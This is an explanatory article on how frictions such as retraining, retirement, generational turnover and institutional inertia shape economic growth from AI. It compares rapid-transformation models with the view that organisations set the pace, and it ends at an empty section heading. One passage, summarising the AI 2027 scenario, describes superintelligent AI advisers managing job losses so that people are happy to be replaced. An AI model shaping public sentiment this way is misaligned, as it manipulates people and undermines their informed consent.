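# How slow retraining, retirement, generational turnover and institutional change affect growth from AI

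## How a new technology turns into growth, and what can slow it

In economics, a friction is anything that slows workers, firms or institutions in adjusting to change, or makes adjusting more expensive. A bookkeeper who needs two years to qualify for other work faces a friction, as does a hospital whose rules require a doctor to sign every diagnosis made by software. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much such frictions will matter for artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect AI that can do most human work to make world output grow faster than any economy ever has, with retraining and slow-moving institutions delaying this by a few years at most. Others expect the same obstacles to make the gains arrive gradually, over decades.

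### From invention to measured output

An invention that nobody uses adds nothing to output. Adoption is the decision of a firm, worker or public body to use a technology. Diffusion is the technology's spread through the economy, which Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe as the result of individual adoption decisions added up over time. Diffusion can also improve the technology itself, because users in new settings learn things that feed back into its development (Hall 2003).

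Managers who are slow to adopt a better technology may have good reason to wait. Hall and Khan (2003) observe in *Adoption of New Technology* that firms usually choose when to adopt a technology, not whether to. The benefits arrive over the whole time the firm uses the technology, but much of the cost, especially the cost of learning, comes at the start and can't be recovered. If the benefits are uncertain, a sensible manager therefore waits until they exceed the costs by some margin. Hall and Khan cite a 1995 study of American car-parts suppliers by Susan Helper, which found that firms that stood to gain a lot from computer-controlled machine tools, but had no stable customer base, adopted them in fewer than half of cases.

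Once enough firms have adopted a technology and reorganised around it, the gain should appear in productivity statistics. The broadest measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, which after rounding leaves TFP growth of 0.8 percent. TFP has grown by an average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987, so a technology that added one percentage point to annual TFP growth would roughly double the usual pace. However, TFP is a residual that also includes the effects of economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of AI.

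### Tasks that limit one another

Most forecasts in this debate come from task-based models, in which people or machines do each of the many tasks that produce output. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, explain the idea with an assembly line, where extra welding on the chassis does not make up for missing brakes. For each task, the firm picks whichever is cheaper, labour or capital, so it automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper option.

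How badly a shortage of one task hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Above one, plenty of the first compensates for a lack of the second. Below one, the scarce task limits output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula, which for two tasks reads

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

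Suppose a firm surveys buildings, with half its staff inspecting sites and half writing reports, and they complete 100 units of each task. With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), and output is 50. If AI lets the staff write ten times as many reports, output rises to about 91, a gain of 82 percent. Even with unlimited reports, output could not exceed 100, because the firm would still complete only 100 inspections. If σ were 2, the same tenfold increase would raise output more than fourfold, and further increases in reports would keep raising output without limit.

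But the report writers now have nothing to do. If they all retrain as inspectors and become as good as the existing ones, the firm completes 200 inspections and output reaches 200. In this example, unlimited AI doubled output, and retraining the report writers doubled it again.

As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, standard task models compare the economy before and after a technological change and assume that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs, but people spend time unemployed or find that their skills do not fit. Friction models include the time or cost of changing jobs.

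Both sides use the formula, so it does not settle who is right. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a version of it in *GATE* (2025), a model in which AI can eventually do every task people now do, leaving no human task to limit output. Jones and Tonetti use it to argue for a slow acceleration, because they expect weak links (tasks that production needs but nobody has yet automated) to persist for decades.

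### The speed of diffusion

The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts, and summarised the differences between places by when the spread began, how fast it went and the level at which it stopped. Hall and Khan give two explanations for the shape. Potential users may value the technology differently, so that most of them adopt it as its cost falls through the middle of the range of their valuations. Or they may value it equally but hear about it from one another, so that it spreads like an epidemic.

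The usual equation for the curve is the logistic,

da/dt = κa(1 − a),

where a is the share of eventual adoption already reached, t is time in years and κ (kappa) sets the speed. The right-hand side is small when hardly anyone has adopted, because there are few users to learn from, and small again when hardly anyone is left to convert.

Under the logistic equation, the main part of the process, from 10 to 90 percent adoption, takes ln(81)/κ years, or about 4.39/κ. This is because the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, a/(1 − a), grows at the constant rate κ and must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. That takes roughly 15 years if κ is 0.3 and 4.4 years if κ is 1.

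Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, studies AI and retraining at exactly these two speeds. The total amount of change is the same in both, but the peak rate of adoption differs. The peak comes at the halfway point and equals κ/4, which is 7.5 percentage points a year on the slower path and 25 on the faster one. A training system that copes with the slower path may be unable to keep up with the faster one.

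The logistic curve describes the number of adopters well, but that number includes a company whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri report that when researchers fitted the curve to measures that include intensity of use, such as electricity produced per person, it fit poorly in 53 percent of the 3,921 pairs of technology and country that they could assess. This matters for AI because a bank where one analyst consults a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI agents both count as adopters, and an adoption curve that treats them alike is a poor guide to output.

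### A higher level or faster growth

A technology can raise output once, or it can cause a lasting increase in the rate at which output grows. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call the first a level effect and the second a growth effect. Forecasters of AI's impact often report one when readers expect the other.

Suppose AI eventually makes an economy 20 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Spread over 5 years, that gain adds about 3.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would be a very large boom for a rich country. Spread over 30 years, it adds about 0.6 points, which would be hard to notice amid recessions and data revisions. In both cases the extra growth then stops. A growth effect, by contrast, is a lasting rise in the growth rate, and it looks modest at first. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 is 20 percent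 ahead after about 37 years, and the gap keeps widening.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the economics editor Timothy Taylor, describes an illustrative calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which the calculation treats as half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19 percent. Taylor also reports Jones's observation that computing power has become vastly cheaper since the early 1970s, yet average American income has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Computers may have helped keep growth from falling below 2 percent, but they did not push it higher for long.

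Other assumptions give far larger gains. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI does 90 percent of tasks almost for free while all other resources move to the remaining 10 percent. With σ again at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. This is still a level effect, but it is large enough that it could produce explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year. Spread evenly, a hundredfold gain meets that definition if it arrives within about 17 years. Over 30 years, growth would be about 17 percent a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible, and their hundredfold figure assumes that all the other resources, including workers, move freely.

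### Four frictions and what they do

Retraining programmes prepare mid-career workers for other work after their tasks have been automated. According to Levy Yeyati, these programmes need instructors, training places, credentials, counselling, help with moving house, and time. Retraining capacity is the number of displaced workers that the programmes can move into new jobs in a year. Governments and firms can expand it, but not quickly.

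Older workers may retire because they think they have too few working years left to justify learning a new trade. Retirement is one form of labour-force exit, which means no longer working or looking for work. Younger people may leave too, for instance on disability benefits. Using an American survey of displaced workers from January 2024, Levy Yeyati estimates exit rates of about 4 percent at ages 20 to 34, 6 percent at 35 to 54 and 18 percent at 55 to 67. The rate rises steeply with age, though some of these people may have returned to work since the survey.

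Generational turnover changes the mix of skills in the workforce even if no one retrains, because students choose what to learn before they start work and then replace older workers who leave. A working life lasts about forty years, so this process is hard to speed up. Turnover matters most where skill specificity is high, meaning that the skills a new technology needs differ greatly from those used in the rest of the economy.

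Institutional inertia is the tendency of organisations, professions, rules and laws to keep working as before after a better method exists. It depends on the behaviour of managers, professional bodies, regulators and legislators. Griliches explained differences in adoption mainly by profit, while sociologists pointed to the structure of organisations and to informal networks. Skinner and Staiger reopen this dispute in *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*. Both sides may be right about different cases. Factory electrification is the standard example of slow reorganisation. The historian Paul David called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", as quoted in Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly find that, with AI so far, conventional companies often change their organisation very little even when individual employees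 get more done.

Any of these frictions can affect growth in three ways. It can delay adoption, which spreads the same eventual gain over more years, like the 20 percent that arrives in 30 years instead of 5. It can make adoption costlier, so the technology arrives on schedule but part of the gain goes on training and on the lost output of people waiting for a new job. Or it can leave a bottleneck, so output settles at a lower level than the technology would allow. Erdil and Besiroglu's example is a law that bars AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. In the surveying firm, a rule that only existing licence-holders may inspect buildings would keep output below 100 for as long as it was in force, however good the AI became.

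A task that AI cannot yet do limits output in the same way as a task that regulation stops it from doing, and the two are easy to confuse in a task-based model. A hospital that keeps all its radiologists may be obeying a regulation, or it may have found that the software misses tumours. Better AI removes the second obstacle but not the first. Forecasters who don't separate the two will misjudge what further technical progress can achieve.

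Those who expect a rapid transformation argue that AI able to do nearly all human work could itself supply the missing labour and do much of the reorganising. Those who focus on organisations and institutions reply that output will grow only as fast as firms reorganise their work and as professions and laws change. Economists who study generations expect much of the adjustment to come from younger workers replacing older ones, which can take decades when the new skills differ greatly from the old ones. Levy Yeyati worries instead that adoption may come too fast, overwhelm retraining and push displaced workers out of the labour force permanently.

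## The case that AI could transform the economy within a few years

A country can add factories, power stations and computers by saving and investing, but it can't add workers this way. A child born this year will start work in about two decades, however badly employers need staff. People who expect AI to transform the economy quickly think it will remove this limit, because a firm could buy AI workers with its profits and use what they earn to buy more. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) single out this point as the one lesson to take from the literature on explosive growth.

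This view rests on rapid-transformation models. In these growth models, once AI can do a task, it soon does it across the economy, so growth rises far above historical rates. Many of them also allow for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its co-authors OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the economist Anton Korinek. People well outside growth theory clearly take the idea seriously, though a "what if" paper doesn't commit any of its co-authors to expecting an intelligence explosion.

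### Workers that a firm can buy

The core argument fits into one production function:

Y = A·K^α·(L + M)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of human workers, M is AI labour counted in human equivalents, and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about 0.3. Adding L and M together is the strong assumption, because it means an AI worker can replace a person at any task.

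In 2019, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, the United States had output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and about 180 million workers. Suppose Americans invest 20 percent of output, or $4 trillion a year, and nothing wears out. If M is fixed, all the investment goes into capital, which grows 5.7 percent in the first year. Output grows only 1.7 percent, because the same workers have slightly more equipment. By the time capital has doubled, output has risen by just 23 percent and is growing about 1 percent a year. Without better technology, growth would keep falling towards zero.

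Now let firms buy AI labour at $15,000 per human equivalent. To grow as fast as possible in the long run, the economy puts 70 percent of its investment into M and 30 percent into K. In the first year this pays for about 187 million AI workers, slightly more than the whole human workforce. Once AI workers far outnumber people, doubling K and M doubles output, so returns stop diminishing and growth settles at a constant rate:

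g = s·A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α) / c^(1−α)

Here s is the share of output invested and c is the cost of an AI worker. With these figures, g is about 1.5 times s, or 30 percent a year, without technical progress.

The $15,000 cost of an AI worker comes from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, combined with the price of computing in 2023. If the true figure is 10^16, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to about 6 percent. Chip prices that halve every two and a half years would make up that difference in a little over eight years. The calculation is also sensitive to depreciation. If chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, investing 20 percent of output would barely replace them. Explosive growth would then require investing 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have done. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they leave out the cost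 of robots and the effect of so much demand on chip prices. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

In this model, an AI worker produces from the day a firm buys it, so there is no delay between AI being able to do a task and doing it. Erdil and Besiroglu do test a delay in investment. If spending takes an average of 3.3 years to become usable capital and AI labour, growth falls from 30 percent to about 18.5 percent. They consider this drop small compared with their uncertainty about the other numbers. That seems fair, but the drop takes growth below their threshold for "explosive".

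The model leaves out retraining and retirement, and a simple calculation shows why its users see little need to include them. Suppose there are nine AI workers for every human. If all the humans permanently stopped working, total labour would fall by 10 percent and output by about 7 percent. That would be a disaster for people who live on wages, but the lost output would be small compared with growth of 30 percent a year. In the surveying firm of the previous section, by contrast, retraining the report writers doubled output because AI could not do inspections. How much retraining matters for growth therefore depends heavily on whether AI leaves any essential task to people.

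### Research that speeds itself up

So far the argument has needed no new ideas. If AI also does research, the economy gains a second feedback loop, which Erdil and Besiroglu write as

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is research spending, λ measures how strongly progress responds to it, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The ratio λ/φ gives the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the American economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so a doubling of research spending eventually raises A by about 25 percent.

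Suppose the economy doubles every input to production and its research spending as well. Output doubles because of the inputs and rises by another quarter because of the ideas, which makes it 2.5 times as large. The richer economy can invest more than twice as much, so the next doubling comes sooner, and growth accelerates. If some inputs, such as land, can't be expanded, then doubling the rest raises output by a factor of 2^β, with β below one. Growth still accelerates as long as

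β + λ/φ > 1,

which here means β above 0.68. Today firms can accumulate capital but not labour, so β is about 0.3 and the sum is only 0.62. Buyable labour would push β towards one.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out how extreme the acceleration could become. In what they call a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. Full automation of goods production has this effect, because output becomes A·K and growth rises with A for as long as technology improves. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Full automation of research can do this, and they show the mechanism with the simplified equation

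dA/dt = A^(1+θ), with θ above zero.

The growth rate of A is then A^θ, which rises with A, and A becomes infinite after 1/(θ·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If θ is 0.5, that takes 20 years when growth starts at 10 percent a year and 100 years when it starts at 2 percent. Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but growth could become extraordinarily fast first.

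Aghion and colleagues also show that an explosion may not require full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, automating a large enough share of them is sufficient. If the returns to research are 0.32 and AI automates the same share of tasks in production and in research, that share must exceed about 76 percent. (Charles Jones has since noted on his copy that the last step of the published proof was wrong, and that Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.) If the elasticity is below one, every task must be automated, because the remaining human tasks hold growth back. An AI that became superintelligent at cognitive work alone would face the same obstacle, since physical tasks are essential. It could cause an explosion in output only by finding ways to make physical work far more productive too.

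Given the 0.32 figure, if AI did all research while people still did most of the production, the sum above would remain at 0.62 and growth would not explode. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research might not. On this evidence, automating research is not enough, and AI also has to be used in the wider economy, where frictions can slow its adoption.

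Aghion and colleagues' growth models take the automated share of tasks as given and don't describe how the economy reaches it. A footnote states the assumption that capital does every task it can do. In the models, workers move at once to the remaining tasks, and the examples leave out retraining, retirement and regulation. The examples set out the conditions for a growth explosion but don't predict one. Jones, who worked on the models, expects growth to accelerate slowly, as his work with Tonetti shows.

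### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. At the time, AI could probably readily automate less than 1 percent.

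Davidson's model measures progress by "effective compute", which is the quality of AI software times the computing power a dollar buys times the dollars spent on the largest training run. He guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If effective compute roughly tripled every year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 8 years. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthened this to 12 years. Davidson then let AI contribute to software research, chip research and general output as it improved, and the time fell to 5 years. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median time was about 3 years, and one run in ten took more than 12.5 years.

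In Davidson's model, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from changing their engineering and workflow to use it, and could finish the changes within a year if they made them a priority. Organisations that don't make them a priority may take much longer, and the model leaves out such lags. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for them and for possible sudden jumps in capability. His personal median for the transition stayed at 3 years, but he put a 10 percent chance on it taking more than 20. He doesn't model delays from retirement or retraining.

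Yet Davidson does rely on workers changing jobs. Under his best guess about how much tasks limit one another, automating half of all tasks could raise output as much as eightfold. Part of that gain comes from workers moving out of the automated tasks, which doubles the labour available for the rest. If retraining failed completely and none of them moved, the same formula would give a fourfold rise, which would still be larger than anything a rich country has experienced in so short a time.

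*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. In the simplest case, AI does all software research and the stock of chips is fixed, so research effort rises in step with software quality. Progress then speeds up only if the returns to research exceed one, meaning that doubling the effort more than doubles software quality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the same condition and calls the evidence that software meets it suggestive but inconclusive.

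With a network, software doesn't have to meet that condition alone. Suppose a doubling of research effort improves software by only 60 percent, so the software loop alone would fade. If better software also helps engineers increase total computing power by 30 percent, effective research effort rises by a factor of 1.6 × 1.3, or 2.08, and the next round goes faster. Higher economic output also funds more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Weak links do not prevent a singularity if task automation advances fast enough.

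Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop would sustain acceleration by itself. They are about 50 percent for the software loop, 65 percent for the loop through better chip designs, and 80 percent for the loop through making more chips, which needs the most construction.

If 5 percent automation outside software is enough for explosive growth, slow-moving institutions matter much less than they seem to. A few software companies, which need no one's licence to automate their own research, could start that growth even if hospitals and courts took decades to adopt AI. This is probably the best reason to think that frictions in the wider economy won't stop a rapid transformation. But the 5 percent is an input to the simulation, and the model does not explain how firms reach it. Retraining and retirement don't enter the condition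 for explosive growth either. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that the boost to the broader economy comes "if such abundant intelligence is deployed throughout the economy".

The research loop may also be slowed because some research has to happen in sequence. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million AI researchers can't necessarily do in a day what a thousand do in three years. An explosion is still likely, according to the article, but it would come later.

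Some leaders of AI laboratories expect the first step, the automation of AI research, soon. According to Lermen (2026), Pachocki predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of that year. Both work for companies that benefit when investors believe such predictions, but they also see unreleased systems.

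### Why frictions might give way

Money is the main reason to expect employers and governments to remove obstacles to AI. Potlogea and Ho put the world's annual wage bill at roughly $50 trillion, so a company that captured 1 percent of it would take in $500 billion a year. Competition also puts pressure on firms, because one that pays $15,000 for an AI worker can undercut a rival that pays a salary every year, and the rival must then reorganise or lose its customers.

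Erdil and Besiroglu apply similar reasoning to governments. A state that restricts AI gives up output and perhaps military strength, while other states may not follow its example. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the regulation of nuclear power. Restrictions would also become harder to enforce. Developers keep finding ways to train a given system with less computing power, so inspectors who can enforce a rule by monitoring a few giant data centres might later have to monitor a vast number of ordinary machines.

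Their historical example is England, which restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, until Parliament gave up. This is good evidence that one country struggles to keep a valuable technology from others. It is weaker evidence about how fast technology spreads, since the restrictions lasted some sixty years, and it doesn't show how quickly a country's own hospitals or law firms will change.

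Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth. They give four of them each a 1 to 10 percent chance of blocking it: research proves too hard, people insist on human-made goods, earlier technologies never raised growth in this way, and physics sets a limit. The other five each get 10 to 33 percent. These are regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that fails to do reliably what its users want, and faulty statistics. Retraining, retirement and generational turnover are not on the list. Because the objections overlap, they don't simply add up the odds. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work.

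They find slow automation more persuasive than most of the other objections. Some tasks, especially physical ones, may need vastly more computing power and data than others, which could spread the gains over 30 or 40 years. They reply that most of the growth would come at the end anyway. In the formula from the previous section, if σ is 0.5 and AI automates 1 percent of all tasks each year while people and other resources move freely to the rest, growth starts at about 2 percent a year. It passes 30 percent only after AI has automated 92 percent of tasks, when each further step removes a large share of the tasks still limiting growth. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be consistent with an explosion later, which makes the theory hard to refute with current data.

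Unreliable AI could be a more lasting obstacle to explosive growth, because people would still have to supervise it. If a quarter of tasks still needed a human and σ were one third, automating everything else would raise output about eightfold. Growth would count as explosive only if that increase happened within eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu think both assumptions are pessimistic but do not rule them out.

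The best-known scenario of a fast transition is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional company automates its own research during 2027, and most of the change in the wider economy comes later. In the darker of the two endings, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual bureaucracy. AI advisers in government handle the job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. *AI 2027* thus considers institutional inertia, but in the scenario governments remove it by decree on the advice of superintelligent AI. The economy has no need to retrain displaced workers, though they still need an income.

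AI researchers have been less confident that deployment follows so closely. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same survey's median date for such machines was 2047, but its median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. The wording of such questions can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap.

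## The case that organisations and institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a long gap between what AI can do and how the economy uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They expect AI to take decades too, even if its capabilities improve very quickly. They disagree with the rapid-transformation models mainly about how quickly adoption follows capability.

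### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to output into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Developers turn the methods into applications, such as a code editor with a model built in. People and firms then adopt the applications. Finally, the applications diffuse as whole organisations, and eventually laws, adapt to them.

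Methods can advance fast, although researchers sometimes slow themselves down by concentrating on popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before making them the basis of the field. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is probably the weakest of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but they think their conclusion holds no matter how much progress in methods speeds up.

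The need for reliability limits how quickly AI applications develop. AlphaZero took a few hours to become better at chess than any human, because it could play against itself and losing a game did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also had a feedback loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied better data. But their progress took over two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people and they could expand only gradually. In other industries, much of what an AI system would need to know isn't written down, so it may have to learn on the job in each industry, or even in each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam results for the same reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

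Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits, even when a product is free and reaches everyone on the same day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use rose sharply. So better product design can quickly remove some barriers to adoption. Even people who have adopted AI may use it very little. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

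The last stage, diffusion, depends on changes that no single user can make. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay, and better technology has long existed, but the many organisations that would have to change together have not agreed to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to expect gradual change. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do, some of which may not exist today. This argument, which is close to the weak-link argument of Jones and Tonetti, depends on there being work AI can't do, so it wouldn't hold for an AI that could do every task more cheaply than a person. The argument from slow diffusion would still apply to such an AI, at least for a while.

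### A bottleneck is only the start of the analysis

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles and people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

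Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligent AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials will still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about this bottleneck, but think they should go on to ask whether researchers could do some of the testing in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures.

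Suppose, for illustration, that it takes four years to find a promising drug and eight more to test and approve it. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. If regulators and researchers also halve the time for testing and approval, it falls to 4.4. A forecaster who expects slow growth because of clinical trials therefore has to show that trials will stay slow.

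Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend such bottlenecks for their own sake. They cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They are thus partly calling for reform, and AI would spread faster than they now expect if governments and firms took their advice.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) suggests that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which he calls "very much a guess". He stresses that he is not pessimistic about the technology itself.

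Cowen begins with cost disease. As some industries become more productive, their prices fall, and the industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. If productivity rises 10 percent a year in half of the economy and not at all in the other half, overall growth is 5 percent. Once the stagnant industries make up 80 percent of spending, growth falls to 2 percent, even though the productive industries are improving as fast as before. Cowen expects government and heavily subsidised industries to be especially slow to use AI well. He told one person who expected rapid change that sitting through a university faculty senate meeting would change their mind.

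Cowen also argues that people become more of a bottleneck as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how many the Food and Drug Administration approves. He draws on the O-ring model, in which one weak performer can spoil everyone else's work. Suppose a job has five steps and succeeds only if all of them do. If AI does four steps with 90 percent reliability each and a person does the fifth with 80 percent, the job succeeds 52 percent of the time. If AI's reliability rises to 99.9 percent, the job succeeds almost 80 percent of the time, and even a perfect AI could not raise that above 80 percent.

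This argument is strong as long as a person has to do one of the steps, but it doesn't apply once an employer can hand the fifth step to AI. Cowen's list of bottlenecks also mixes different kinds of obstacle. Drug regulators and staff who hate AI are frictions, but a shortage of energy would limit output even if everyone adapted immediately.

Like Charles Jones, he points to America's steady growth of about 2 percent a year, and he admits he can't explain it. The pattern is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of 30 percent growth. But nobody knows what produced it, so it may not continue if AI could do most human work.

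### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen all use the electrification of factories as evidence. Paul David, who made the comparison famous, used it in *Computer and Dynamo* to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity.

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel powered most nineteenth-century factories, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. It turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, which turned all day even if only a few machines were working. A breakdown could stop the whole factory.

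Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. The shafts disappeared only with unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. According to Devine, electricity supplied less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899. The share was 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

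Replacing the steam engine saved owners little, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work was done, and overhead cranes could move materials through space that belts had filled. In 1901, the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from firms that were pleased with electricity, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

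The timing of the productivity boom fits this account. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause. But the labour market had also changed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright attribute the boom to the combination of this change and electrification, so factories learning to use electricity explains only part of it.

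### Investment that the statistics miss

While a firm redesigns its work, some of its staff write new procedures, clean up data and train colleagues. This work is an investment, because it will raise output for years. But statisticians mostly don't count it as one, since it produces nothing the firm could sell. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

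Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI, and the reorganisation they complete each year is worth 10 units. The statistics show productivity falling 10 percent, because they count the 90 units still produced but not the investment. In the third year the ten workers return to production and output reaches 110, so measured productivity is 10 percent above its starting point. This overstates the gain in efficiency, because the firm has built up 20 units of capital that the statistics do not count. If capital earns 20 percent a year, 4 of the 10 extra units are a return on that investment, and the true gain in efficiency is only about 6 percent.

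Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, summarise this work as implying that the need for such investment can delay the measured gains from a major technology and produce a take-off later. For AI, this means that weak productivity figures can't show whether firms are failing to benefit or are still preparing to. But for several years, an optimist can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure. To test that explanation, researchers need direct evidence of whether firms are reorganising, such as how many hours staff spend on it.

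The J-curve also involves a real loss of output, separate from the measurement error. In the example, customers went without 20 units during the two years of reorganisation. Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, the economy would have to bear this loss before it saw the full benefit.

### Why AT&T needed 90 years to replace its operators

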